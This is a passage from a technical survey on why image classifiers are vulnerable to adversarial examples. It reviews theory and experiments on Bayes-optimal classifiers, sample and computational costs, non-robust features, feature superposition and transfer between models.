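They also started this network at a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss fell, but adversarial examples had returned after 1,000 steps. Training moved the network away from a robust function because the objective included only the average loss, not the worst case.

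*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses a different rule, which links two points if the distance between them is below a threshold slightly above $\sqrt2$. In high dimensions, almost all pairs on the inner sphere are about $\sqrt2$ apart, so they are linked, while pairs on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, so they are not. A small perturbation doesn't change the links, so the resulting classifier is robust.

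### How far apart the classes are

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be concentrated, meaning that most of its probability lies in a region whose volume is exponentially small in the dimension. Photographs plausibly meet this condition, since random pixel values almost never look like a cat. People also seem to classify images robustly with few errors, and *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) counts this as evidence that robust classifiers exist. The evidence is imperfect because nobody can attack human vision as thoroughly as they can attack a network with PGD.

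Concentration isn't sufficient, because two concentrated classes can still be next to each other. Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, show that the Bayes classifier is also the most robust one if the classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. In their example of classes that touch, one class fills the left half of a unit square and the other fills the right half. If 60% of inputs come from the right half and the radius is 0.05, the Bayes classifier has a clean error of zero and an adversarial error of 10%. The best robust classifier moves the boundary 0.05 to the left, which lowers the adversarial error to 8% but raises the clean error to 4%. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, prove that under certain conditions on the data, this conflict fades at small radii because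 the best robust classifiers converge to the Bayes classifier as the radius goes to zero.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in real data sets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation radius of 0.031. In MNIST, the smallest distance is about 0.74, compared with usual radii of 0.1 to 0.3. A classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest training image would therefore be correct and robust at these radii on every training image.

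This evidence is weaker than it seems. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest of 3,072 differences in pixel values, and almost any two photographs differ by at least 0.2 in one of them. Near-duplicates aside, the distances between classes would be similar if the labels were random, even though no classifier could then predict the labels of new images better than chance. The measured distances therefore don't show whether a classifier that is robust on the training images can also be accurate on new ones.

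### Images with a known Bayes classifier

A direct test needs realistic images for which the best classifier can be calculated. Richardson and Weiss (2020) built 15 such data sets in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*. Twelve came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and three from MNIST. Each has two classes, such as smiling and not smiling.

They fitted a separate statistical model to the images of each class. Each model is a mixture of flat clouds that spread out along ten directions (six for digits), with only a little noise in every other direction. They then drew new training and test images from the fitted models. These images are somewhat blurry but recognizable and varied. Each model has a formula for the probability of any image, so the Bayes classifier compares the image's probabilities under the two classes. Its accuracy was close to 100% on every data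 set.

Whether this classifier is robust depends on the noise around the clouds. If all clouds have the same small noise and comparable spreads, the Bayes classifier in effect assigns each input to the class of the nearest cloud. Let $d$ be the smallest distance between clouds of different classes. A change of length $\delta$ alters the distance to any cloud by at most $\delta$, so no change shorter than $d/2$ can cause a misclassification.

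Even a perfect learner can be fragile if the noise differs between classes. Suppose two classes are normally distributed along a line, both centred at zero, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The Bayes classifier assigns an input to the narrow class if it lies within 0.03 of zero. It is wrong only 1.3% of the time, but an adversary who can move inputs by 0.04 can fool it on almost every input from the narrow class. Richardson and Weiss regard such asymmetry as a more general version of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

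Neither result depends on the number of dimensions. In one demonstration, each class consisted of noisy copies of a single face, and each image contained 49,152 numbers. The Bayes classifier was robust, but a convolutional network trained on the same data was fragile.

Each of the 15 tasks had a symmetric version, in which all clouds had the same small noise, and an asymmetric version, which added a much noisier cloud to each class. Fooling the Bayes classifier that separates male from female faces took a change of average Euclidean length 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. On faces, changes below 1.5 are almost invisible, while changes of about 3 clearly alter the picture.

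They then trained three kinds of classifier on the symmetric data, where a robust and accurate classifier certainly exists. Two were SVMs, one linear and one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which adds up smooth bumps centred on training images. The table gives the average length of the changes that fooled each classifier.

| Task | Bayes classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
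|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

In all 15 cases, the network was accurate but easier to fool than the Bayes classifier, with a larger gap for faces than for digits. More filters, more layers and longer training did not help, and neither did increasing the training set to a million images. The RBF SVM, trained on the same data as the network, was much more robust. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, produced a robust network at only one of its settings, and that network was significantly less accurate than the RBF SVM.

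The kernel machine's success needs some qualification. It was perfectly accurate on the digits, but its accuracy on faces ranged from 86% to 100%, while the network's never fell below 98%. Richardson and Weiss also chose the narrowest bumps that still gave high accuracy, and when the bumps were too wide, the machine behaved like the fragile linear SVM. Their attack on the kernel machine failed for 4% to 26% of test images, and they left these failures out of the averages. The attack follows gradients, which can nearly vanish between narrow bumps, so it may have missed smaller changes that would have fooled the machine.

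Results on real photographs were similar, although the best possible classifier for them is unknown. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the RBF SVM was harder to fool than the network but 7% less accurate on average. The synthetic faces resemble the originals closely enough that networks trained on them lost only about 5 percentage points of accuracy on real photographs.

These experiments are the best evidence that neither the data nor the dimension forces a classifier to be fragile. They are also evidence against sample size as the explanation, since a different learner did much better with the same images. However, the network and the kernel machine differ in which functions they can represent, as well as in how they choose among them. A large network can probably approximate the Bayes classifier for these data, but Richardson and Weiss did not show that theirs could, so part of the gap may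 come from the model class.

Several classifiers may share the lowest clean risk, so clean accuracy often can't determine which to choose. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples in regions that have zero probability under the data distribution. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows how gradient descent can end up with such a classifier. Suppose 3,000 coordinates are zero in every training input. A linear classifier's weights on them keep their random starting values throughout training. These weights don't affect the output on clean inputs, but if they have magnitude about 1, an adversary can lower the output by about 1 with a change of length $1/\sqrt{3000}$, or about 0.018, in those coordinates.

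### A proposed limit from overlapping classes

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives a more pessimistic result, an upper limit on certified robust accuracy. This is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a program can prove that no permitted change alters the label. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, Zhang and Sun calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49%. The best method they cite had reached 62.84%.

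The calculation first estimates each class's probability distribution by placing a smooth bump on every image. It then spreads each input's label evenly over all the points within the radius. They argue that robust training has to do something similar. Where classes are close together, the spread-out labels overlap. Finally, the calculation counts as lost every point of the spread-out distribution near a change in the most likely label, along with any remaining overlap elsewhere.

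Both stages are open to doubt. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so in 3,072 dimensions the estimated overlap depends heavily on the width of the bumps. The last step also counts points that are not real inputs. Suppose one class is distributed evenly between −1.1 and −0.1, the other between 0.1 and 1.1, and each input can be changed by up to 0.1. A threshold at zero classifies every input correctly, and no permitted change moves an input across it. Yet the formula gives an unavoidable error of 2.5%, because it treats the spread-out points as inputs.

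The limit also conflicts with measured results. Frank cites a robust accuracy of 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard scores slightly higher. A model that withstands changes of 8/255 also withstands changes of 2/255, so these models seem to exceed the limit at four times the radius. Their robustness was measured with attacks, while the limit concerns proofs, but the derivation of the limit doesn't depend on how robustness is proved, so it should also apply to these models. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so either they missed errors on several percent of the images or the limit is too low.

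Zhang and Sun are more convincing when they argue that some error is unavoidable. They report that people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. A small photograph can lose the details that would distinguish a dog from a cat, and no learner can recover them.

### The cost in training examples

Schmidt and colleagues base their sample-size argument on a simple model with two equally likely classes. An input with label $y=\pm1$ is $y\theta$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. Here $\theta$ is an unknown list of $d$ numbers, each about 1 in size.

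A natural learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get an estimate $w$ of $\theta$, and predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. Averaging $n$ examples leaves noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in every coordinate of $w$. On a new input, the correct signal adds up to about $d$ because the errors in $w$ mostly cancel. But an adversary who can change each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $w$, where nothing cancels. When the estimate is noisy, that sum is about $0.8\,d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The signal survives the attack only if

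$$d>0.8\,\varepsilon\,\frac{d\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2.$$

Schmidt and colleagues let $\sigma$ grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, the fastest rate at which one example is still enough for high clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. The table gives approximate errors of the averaging rule for $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$.

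| Training examples | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | about 70% |
| 9 | below 0.001% | about 1% |
| 25 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

Using $\theta$ itself as the weights would give almost no errors of either kind. But Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can improve on the $\sqrt d$ rate by more than a logarithmic factor. In this model, the result counts against the estimation-centric explanation, because a robust classifier exists but no choice rule can find it with too few examples.

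The extra data needed in this model is limited, since $\sqrt d$ is only about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, and unlabelled or generated images may supply part of it. The model also doesn't fit the experiments of Richardson and Weiss, where training on a million images didn't make the network robust.

### The cost in computation

Even with enough data, learning a robust classifier might take too much computation. Bubeck and colleagues prove that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one from relatively few examples. They also construct a two-class task where an ordinary linear classifier is easy to learn and accurate but not robust. A robust classifier exists for this task, and the data contain enough information to identify it, but any method of a certain kind needs exponentially many steps to find it.

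The result is restricted to statistical query algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the data and never examine individual examples. Gradient descent is close to this, since each step uses an average gradient. On such a task, a robust function exists but the learner misses it, as the estimation-centric explanation holds. The proposed remedy of changing how models learn still fails, because every practical statistical query algorithm misses the function too.

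Nobody has shown that photographs resemble the constructed task. Defended networks reach about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in feasible computing time, so computational limits do not rule out large gains over ordinary training. They could explain part of the remaining gap.

### Learning a function outside the class

*VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves a result that favours changing the learning rule. A proper learner must output a function from the model class, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote of several functions from the class. For ordinary classification, a proper learner that minimizes training error succeeds whenever the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points to which the functions in the class can assign every possible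 combination of labels.

That guarantee fails for robust classification, even when the class has VC dimension 1 and contains a perfectly robust function. A simplified version of the construction has 300 inputs, all far apart and labeled +1. Every function in the class classifies all 300 correctly but has one flaw near each of exactly 100 of them. A flaw is a point within the adversary's reach where the function outputs −1. The class has one function for every possible choice of the 100 inputs, and no two functions have a flaw at the same point.

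Suppose the data is spread evenly over 200 of the inputs, chosen at random. One function has all its flaws near the other 100, so its adversarial risk is zero. A proper learner trained on 100 examples can avoid flaws near those, but the function it chooses must then have 100 flaws among the remaining inputs, of which there are at least 200. At least half of these remaining inputs occur in the data, so on average at least 50 of the flaws are near inputs that occur in the data, and the adversarial risk is at least 25%. Larger versions of the same construction create this problem for any sample size.

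A majority vote among any three functions in the example is robust, because each flaw belongs to only one function and the other two outvote it. All the functions fit the clean data perfectly, so the learner fails only because it must pick one of them. Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper learner, which may output a function outside the class, can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension.

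The general guarantee is far from practical, because the number of examples it requires can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, which is very large for neural networks. Voting helps only if the functions have different flaws. But in the setting that Vardi and colleagues studied, the same small perturbation fools every ReLU network that gradient flow can reach, so it would also fool a majority vote among them.

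## Whether adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data

In most of the mechanisms described so far, fragility comes from a defect in the learned function, such as a dip beside a training point. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a network can be fragile without any such defect. Training a network only for accuracy does not stop it from using faint patterns that really predict the label, even if people don't notice them and an adversary can easily reverse them.

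### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Labels $y$ are +1 or −1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho,$$

and $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still correlates with the label after the worst change $\delta$ in the permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

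$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with $\gamma=0$, so an adversary can make it point to the wrong label on average.

For example, suppose each input has two numbers. The first is normally distributed around $y$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second around $0.1y$ with a standard deviation of 0.02. The adversary can move the input by a Euclidean distance of 0.2.

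| Feature | Correlation with the label | The same under attack | Clean error if used alone | Adversarial error if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.89 | 0.72 | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Second number | 0.98 | −0.98 | below 0.0001% | above 99.99% |

The Bayes classifier uses both numbers but gives the second about 60 times the weight of the first, so it is almost perfect on clean inputs and almost always wrong under attack. Even a perfect learner would be fragile here, as with Richardson and Weiss's asymmetric classes. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for two normally distributed classes, a classifier with the true parameters is fragile to the extent that the geometry of the data differs from the norm that limits the adversary.

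### Training on altered images

Their experiments look for such features in photographs. One of them tries to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. Take an adversarially trained network and record its activations in the last layer before the output for some training image.
2. Start from another training image, chosen at random, and adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same activations.
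3. Give the adjusted image the label of the image from step 1.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

Because the starting image is random, any pattern that the robust network ignores should be unrelated to the new label. The new network was accurate on clean images and much more robust than an ordinary one. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues quote clean accuracies of 85.4% and 82.3% for the two versions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023).

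Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, conclude that no part of ordinary training, such as gradient descent or overparameterization, makes networks fragile on every data set. The estimation-centric explanation doesn't require ordinary training to have that effect. The wave model also became robust under the same learning rule when its training points were more closely spaced. And the altered images came from a network that adversarial training had made robust, so they helped the ordinary learner find a robust function.

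The gain in robustness is also smaller than it first seemed. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255, half the usual radius, and measured a robust accuracy of 12.4%. When they trained an encoder on the altered images and then fitted a linear classifier to its output, robust accuracy was 3.5%. They found that the result depends heavily on data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of images during training.

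### Training on the wrong labels

The other experiment is harder to dismiss. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and chose a wrong class for every training image. They changed each image slightly so that the network assigned it to that class, then labelled it accordingly. On CIFAR-10 the changes had a Euclidean length of 0.5, which alters a typical colour value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. To a person, the changed images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

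The wrong class was either chosen at random for each image or fixed for each original class. In the fixed version, every cat might be labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". The table shows accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with broader classes.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
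| Altered images, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned from the fixed version would call every new deer a dog and score zero. The network called many of them deer, because the images labelled "deer" in its training set showed cats but also contained whatever the first network had treated as evidence of a deer.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples only exploit fitting errors. Suppose the first network had, by chance, put a large weight on a pattern unrelated to deer. Its adversarial examples would contain that pattern, and the new network would learn to detect it. But the pattern would be no more common in real photographs of deer than in other photographs, so the new network would do no better than guessing. If it learned from the visible animals instead, it would do worse than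 guessing.

The version with random labels is weaker evidence, because the small changes can also carry traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the adversary can change it by 0.1. Random labels are initially unrelated to the feature, but moving every image 0.1 towards its new label creates a slight correlation. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), a linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the random version. After training on the fixed version, it reached 6.8%, less than the 10% expected from guessing. In the fixed version, a dog labelled "cat" has a feature value of −0.9, so the classifier learns to associate negative values with cats, which is wrong for clean images.

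More recent theory confirms that networks can learn from such images. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* shows this for networks with one hidden layer and training inputs at right angles to each other, even if the adversary changes only a few pixels. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that wide networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples make the same predictions as networks trained on clean data. Because this result holds for any data distribution, the experiment is less informative about photographs. An adversarial perturbation depends on what the first network learned, so a second network may recover much of the first network's function from it, including the parts that aren't fragile.

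### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 for which the relabelling experiment fails. An ordinary attack changes a dog so that one network $f$ sees a plane, and in doing so it may add something typical of planes, such as a little blue. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks $f_i$ of the same kind and searched for changes that minimize

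$$L(f,x,\text{plane})+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,\text{dog}),$$

where $L$ is the loss. The change must fool $f$ while the other ten networks still see a dog. At the usual radius of 8/255, this attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD. The changes almost never fooled newly trained networks.

Nakkiran then labeled every altered image as the class it imitated, which was always the next class in a fixed order. A new network trained on ordinary PGD examples classified 23.7% of clean images correctly. A network trained on the new kind learned nothing useful from the perturbations, even though they had fooled the original network. It classified only 2.5% of clean images correctly and assigned 75.9% to the class after the correct one, as a person would after learning from the visible content.

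Nakkiran also built a data set that has no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when a ResNet18 was trained to fit nearly all of 10,000 training labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its predictions on almost every test image. The ResNet18's vulnerability clearly came from fitting the label noise.

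Another objection, from Nakkiran, is that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous, because every data distribution with a robust feature also has non-robust ones. Changing a robust feature's value only at points that have zero probability, chosen so that every real image has one nearby, creates a new feature. It agrees with the old one on all the data, so it is just as useful, but it is not robust because an adversary can move an image to a changed point.

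The original team, Engstrom and colleagues, accepted the examples but not the conclusion that they refute the account. They write that they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data set is the only cause. They argue that "adversarial examples will not just go away as we fix bugs in our models", because standard attacks also exploit features that generalize. They add that networks trained on the fixed wrong labels follow the invisible pattern more often than the visible one. Nakkiran's own runs with PGD only partly agree. When the Euclidean norm limited the changes, 33.2% of predictions followed the invisible pattern and 27.3% the visible one, but under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, 23.7% followed the invisible pattern and 40.4% the visible one.

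The reply answers the objection about fitting errors, but Nakkiran's attack still matters for defence. There are many fragile directions that carry no information, and an adversary needs only one, so a network could ignore every non-robust pattern in the data and still be fragile.

### Patterns that only one kind of training uses

Li and colleagues doubt that a pattern is truly useful if only one kind of learner can use it. Much as Ilyas and colleagues had done, they used supervised networks, which learn from labels, to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10. They then trained networks on each version with supervised learning and with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and a diffusion model removes added noise. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned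 and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with natural images.

The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one, which worked well only for supervised learning. Non-robust features extracted from the three other kinds of network were equally hard to reuse. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than real features.

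This conclusion depends on a stricter meaning of "useful". A faint pattern can predict the label well but barely help to fill in a missing patch, because it accounts for so little of the patch. The relabelling experiment requires only that the pattern predict labels on new images, and poor results on other tasks don't show that it fails to do so. The comparison does show that the training objective affects which fragile patterns a network learns, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

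### Interference between features

Another recent explanation focuses on how a network stores what it has learned. Networks seem to represent features as directions in the space of their activations, and a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles. A network can store more features than that if it lets the directions overlap, which interpretability researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, then reading off feature $j$ gives

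$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations. The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small, because few features are active at once and their contributions partly cancel. But an adversary can choose changes that all push the same way. If 100 features overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 1 to the reading for $j$.

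Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on a synthetic task. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the label was the class with the most evidence. The network had to pass everything through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. If the matrix $W_e$ maps the input to that layer and $w_j$ is the direction for class $j$, the most efficient attack from class $j$ to class $k$ has the direction

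$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the layer had one dimension per class, the class directions no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The evidence from photographs is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how well overlap between class directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target. When the narrow layer had two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but the network's clean accuracy was only 59%. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the more accurate network, so overlap in the last layer probably isn't the main reason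 for its fragility. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not that it is necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that their analysis of deep networks covers only the output layer, not features recovered from earlier layers.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made the model more fragile, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because nobody knows how to vary superposition directly in a real network. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a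 few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder reproduced the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks had less superposition.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment, because adversarial examples would combine many useful features that happen to interfere with the target. On this account, the network learns these features from the data, but they are fragile because of how it stores them. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another.

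Whether this supports the estimation-centric explanation depends on why the features overlap. If a layer is too narrow, no choice of weights can keep them apart, so the model class causes the overlap. But in transformers with 384 dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the networks effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlap and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Those networks had enough dimensions to separate the ten classes, but the training procedure led them to use fewer.

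### A pattern in the data or a product of the fit

Narang and colleagues relate the features account to their own model by treating the constant function as a robust, informative feature and the aliases as uninformative features. The minimum-norm fit combines them into a function that is informative but not robust. The learning process can therefore create a useful but non-robust feature.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, describes the same construction in a linear model. Goh adds a third number, $x_3$, to the two-number example, which is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. On clean data, the feature $x_1+100x_3$ predicts the label nearly as well as $x_1$ alone. But moving $x_3$ by 0.02 shifts the feature by 2, enough to flip its typical value from 1 to −1. The feature meets the definition of useful and non-robust, although all its predictive power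 comes from $x_1$, which is robust, and $x_3$ only adds noise that makes it fragile. Goh contrasts this with a feature that adds up many fragile patterns, each of which predicts the label slightly.

The experiment with fixed wrong labels can distinguish these two cases, as Engstrom and colleagues point out. In the contaminated feature, the adversary changes only the useless part. A new learner that relies on $x_3$ will guess on clean data, and one that relies on $x_1$ will have learned the wrong labels, so neither can do better than chance.

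The wave model fails this test as well. When each of the 100 training points in the fragile example is moved about 0.0003 into the dip on its right and labelled −1, the points still form an even grid. Shifting a function along the line does not change its norm, so the new fit is the old one shifted slightly, with its sign reversed. Its accuracy on clean inputs is 1.7%, whereas networks trained in the same way on CIFAR-10 reached 43.7%. The wave model's adversarial examples are therefore more like those Nakkiran constructed than those standard attacks find on photographs, which weakens the reconciliation that Narang and colleagues propose.

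But passing the test doesn't clear the learner. Consider the data with 100 clusters from the discussion of gradient descent, and a linear rule that adds up the 50 coordinates of the positive clusters and subtracts the 50 of the negative ones. An adversary can fool it by changing each coordinate by 0.3 towards the other label. Suppose a new linear rule fits these altered inputs exactly, with the wrong labels. A former positive input now has 19.7 in its own coordinate, −0.3 in the other 49 positive coordinates and 0.3 in the 50 negative ones. If the rule gives weight $a$ to positive coordinates and $-a$ to negative ones, its output is

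$$a\,(19.7-14.7-15)=-10a.$$

The output has to be −1, so $a$ is 0.1, and the new rule classifies every clean input correctly. The adversary used real patterns, since every coordinate predicts the label. But a network with one thresholded neuron per cluster would withstand changes more than four times as large, so the original learner did not learn a robust function that was available.

The two accounts therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The data can contain fragile patterns that predict the label, and relying on them can still be a failure of the learning method when a robust alternative is just as accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution that many classifiers label with perfect accuracy. Standard training finds a fragile one, while robust training finds one that is also perfectly robust. *Feature Purification* (2020) similarly proves that, for certain tasks,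 ReLU networks learn non-robust features from clean data and adversarial training makes those features robust. The remaining disagreement is over whether a photograph classifier that stops using fragile patterns loses accuracy that no robust pattern can restore.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by combining fixed wrong labels with images for which the best classifier is known. The synthetic faces of Richardson and Weiss would be suitable, because in their symmetric version the Bayes classifier is both accurate and robust. If a new network trained on mislabelled adversarial faces classified clean faces well, the original network must have relied on real but fragile patterns when it could have used robust ones. If the new network did no better than chance, the original network's fragility more likely came from useless patterns picked up in fitting. Either result would be an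 estimation failure on those images. A cleaner fit might be enough to remove useless patterns, but if the patterns were real but fragile, training would have to favour robust ones, and accuracy on clean images alone doesn't provide that preference.

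## What the explanation predicts and what trained networks show

Narang and colleagues tested their theory on sine waves and polynomials. It also has consequences for trained networks, which other researchers' experiments can check:

1. Narang and colleagues themselves predict that adversarial examples appear once the learner recovers too little of the true function.
2. They also predict that the errors lie close to training points, provided that the features behave like waves.
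3. If so, adversarial examples made for one model should rarely fool a model trained on different data. This is an inference from the wave model and not a claim of theirs.
4. A learner that doesn't fit its training data exactly should be less fragile. This is also an inference, and a looser one.

### How much of the true function a network recovers

Nobody seems to have tested the threshold on a trained image classifier. Researchers would have to measure how much of the true function the network had learned, and nobody can write that function down for photographs.

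The closest substitute is the quadratic network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on their concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. After a rotation of the coordinates, it assigns an input $z$ to the outer sphere if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2>1.$$

The network makes no errors anywhere if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. A random input spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so its sum depends mostly on the average coefficient. But an adversary can move the input towards the coordinates with the worst coefficients. If the coefficients average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about half of them are outside the permitted range, yet the chance of an error on a random input is far below one in a trillion.

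Training on a million fixed examples left the network in this kind of state, so a trained network can recover a function well enough to be accurate but not well enough to be robust. This agrees with the general idea behind the prediction but not with its details, because the wave model becomes fragile when the constant's share drops below about 0.18, while the quadratic network has no single share that could cross such a threshold.

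### Where the errors lie

One experiment with concentric spheres does find errors tied to the training sample. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) projects each training point onto the other sphere, where the opposite label is correct. The projected points have the same distribution as the original data, just as a fresh test set would, yet a network trained by gradient descent misclassifies all of them. The paper credits this observation to Nagarajan and Kolter.

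These errors differ from the dips in the wave model because the network keeps a training point's label too far from that point, whereas the wave model's prediction changes too close to it. The true label also changes during the projection, so the projected points aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense.

The adversarial examples that Gilmer and colleagues found on the spheres are far from the training points. Even with 50 million training examples, a test point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.2 from the nearest one. The errors were only about 0.18 from the test points, so they were roughly 1 from any training example. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts localized errors only for some kinds of features.

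Random noise can also test the explanation. In the worked example of the wave model, the regions of error are so narrow that shifting an adversarial input by a random amount of up to 0.01, the same limit the adversary has, restores the right label about 98% of the time. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) speculated that real networks are similar, with rare pockets of error scattered as densely as the rational numbers.

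In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) added random noise to adversarial images for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their attack changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 and cut CLIP's average accuracy over 16 data sets from 61.5% to 2.7%. Adding random noise of up to 4/255 to the attacked images raised accuracy only to 3.9%. Small amounts of noise also changed CLIP's internal representation of attacked images less than that of clean ones. The regions where CLIP makes errors therefore can't be tiny isolated pockets. They could still be thin in the direction of the attack, because images have so many dimensions that random noise hardly moves them in any particular direction.

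### Transfer between models trained on different data

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model other than the one it was made for. The wave model predicts that two models trained on the same grid of points have identical dips, so every adversarial example transfers between them. If the second grid is shifted by a random amount, a dip in the first model falls at a random place relative to the second grid. In the worked example, an adversarial example made for the first model then fools the second 1.7% of the time, no more often than an unaltered input does.

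Szegedy and colleagues ran this test on MNIST. They split the 60,000 training images into two halves, trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half, and trained a third network on the other. For each network, they searched for the smallest change to each test image that made the network misclassify it. These changes had a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then enlarged the changes to 0.1. The table shows how often the other networks misclassified the altered images.

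| Network tested | Changes of about 0.06 | Changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
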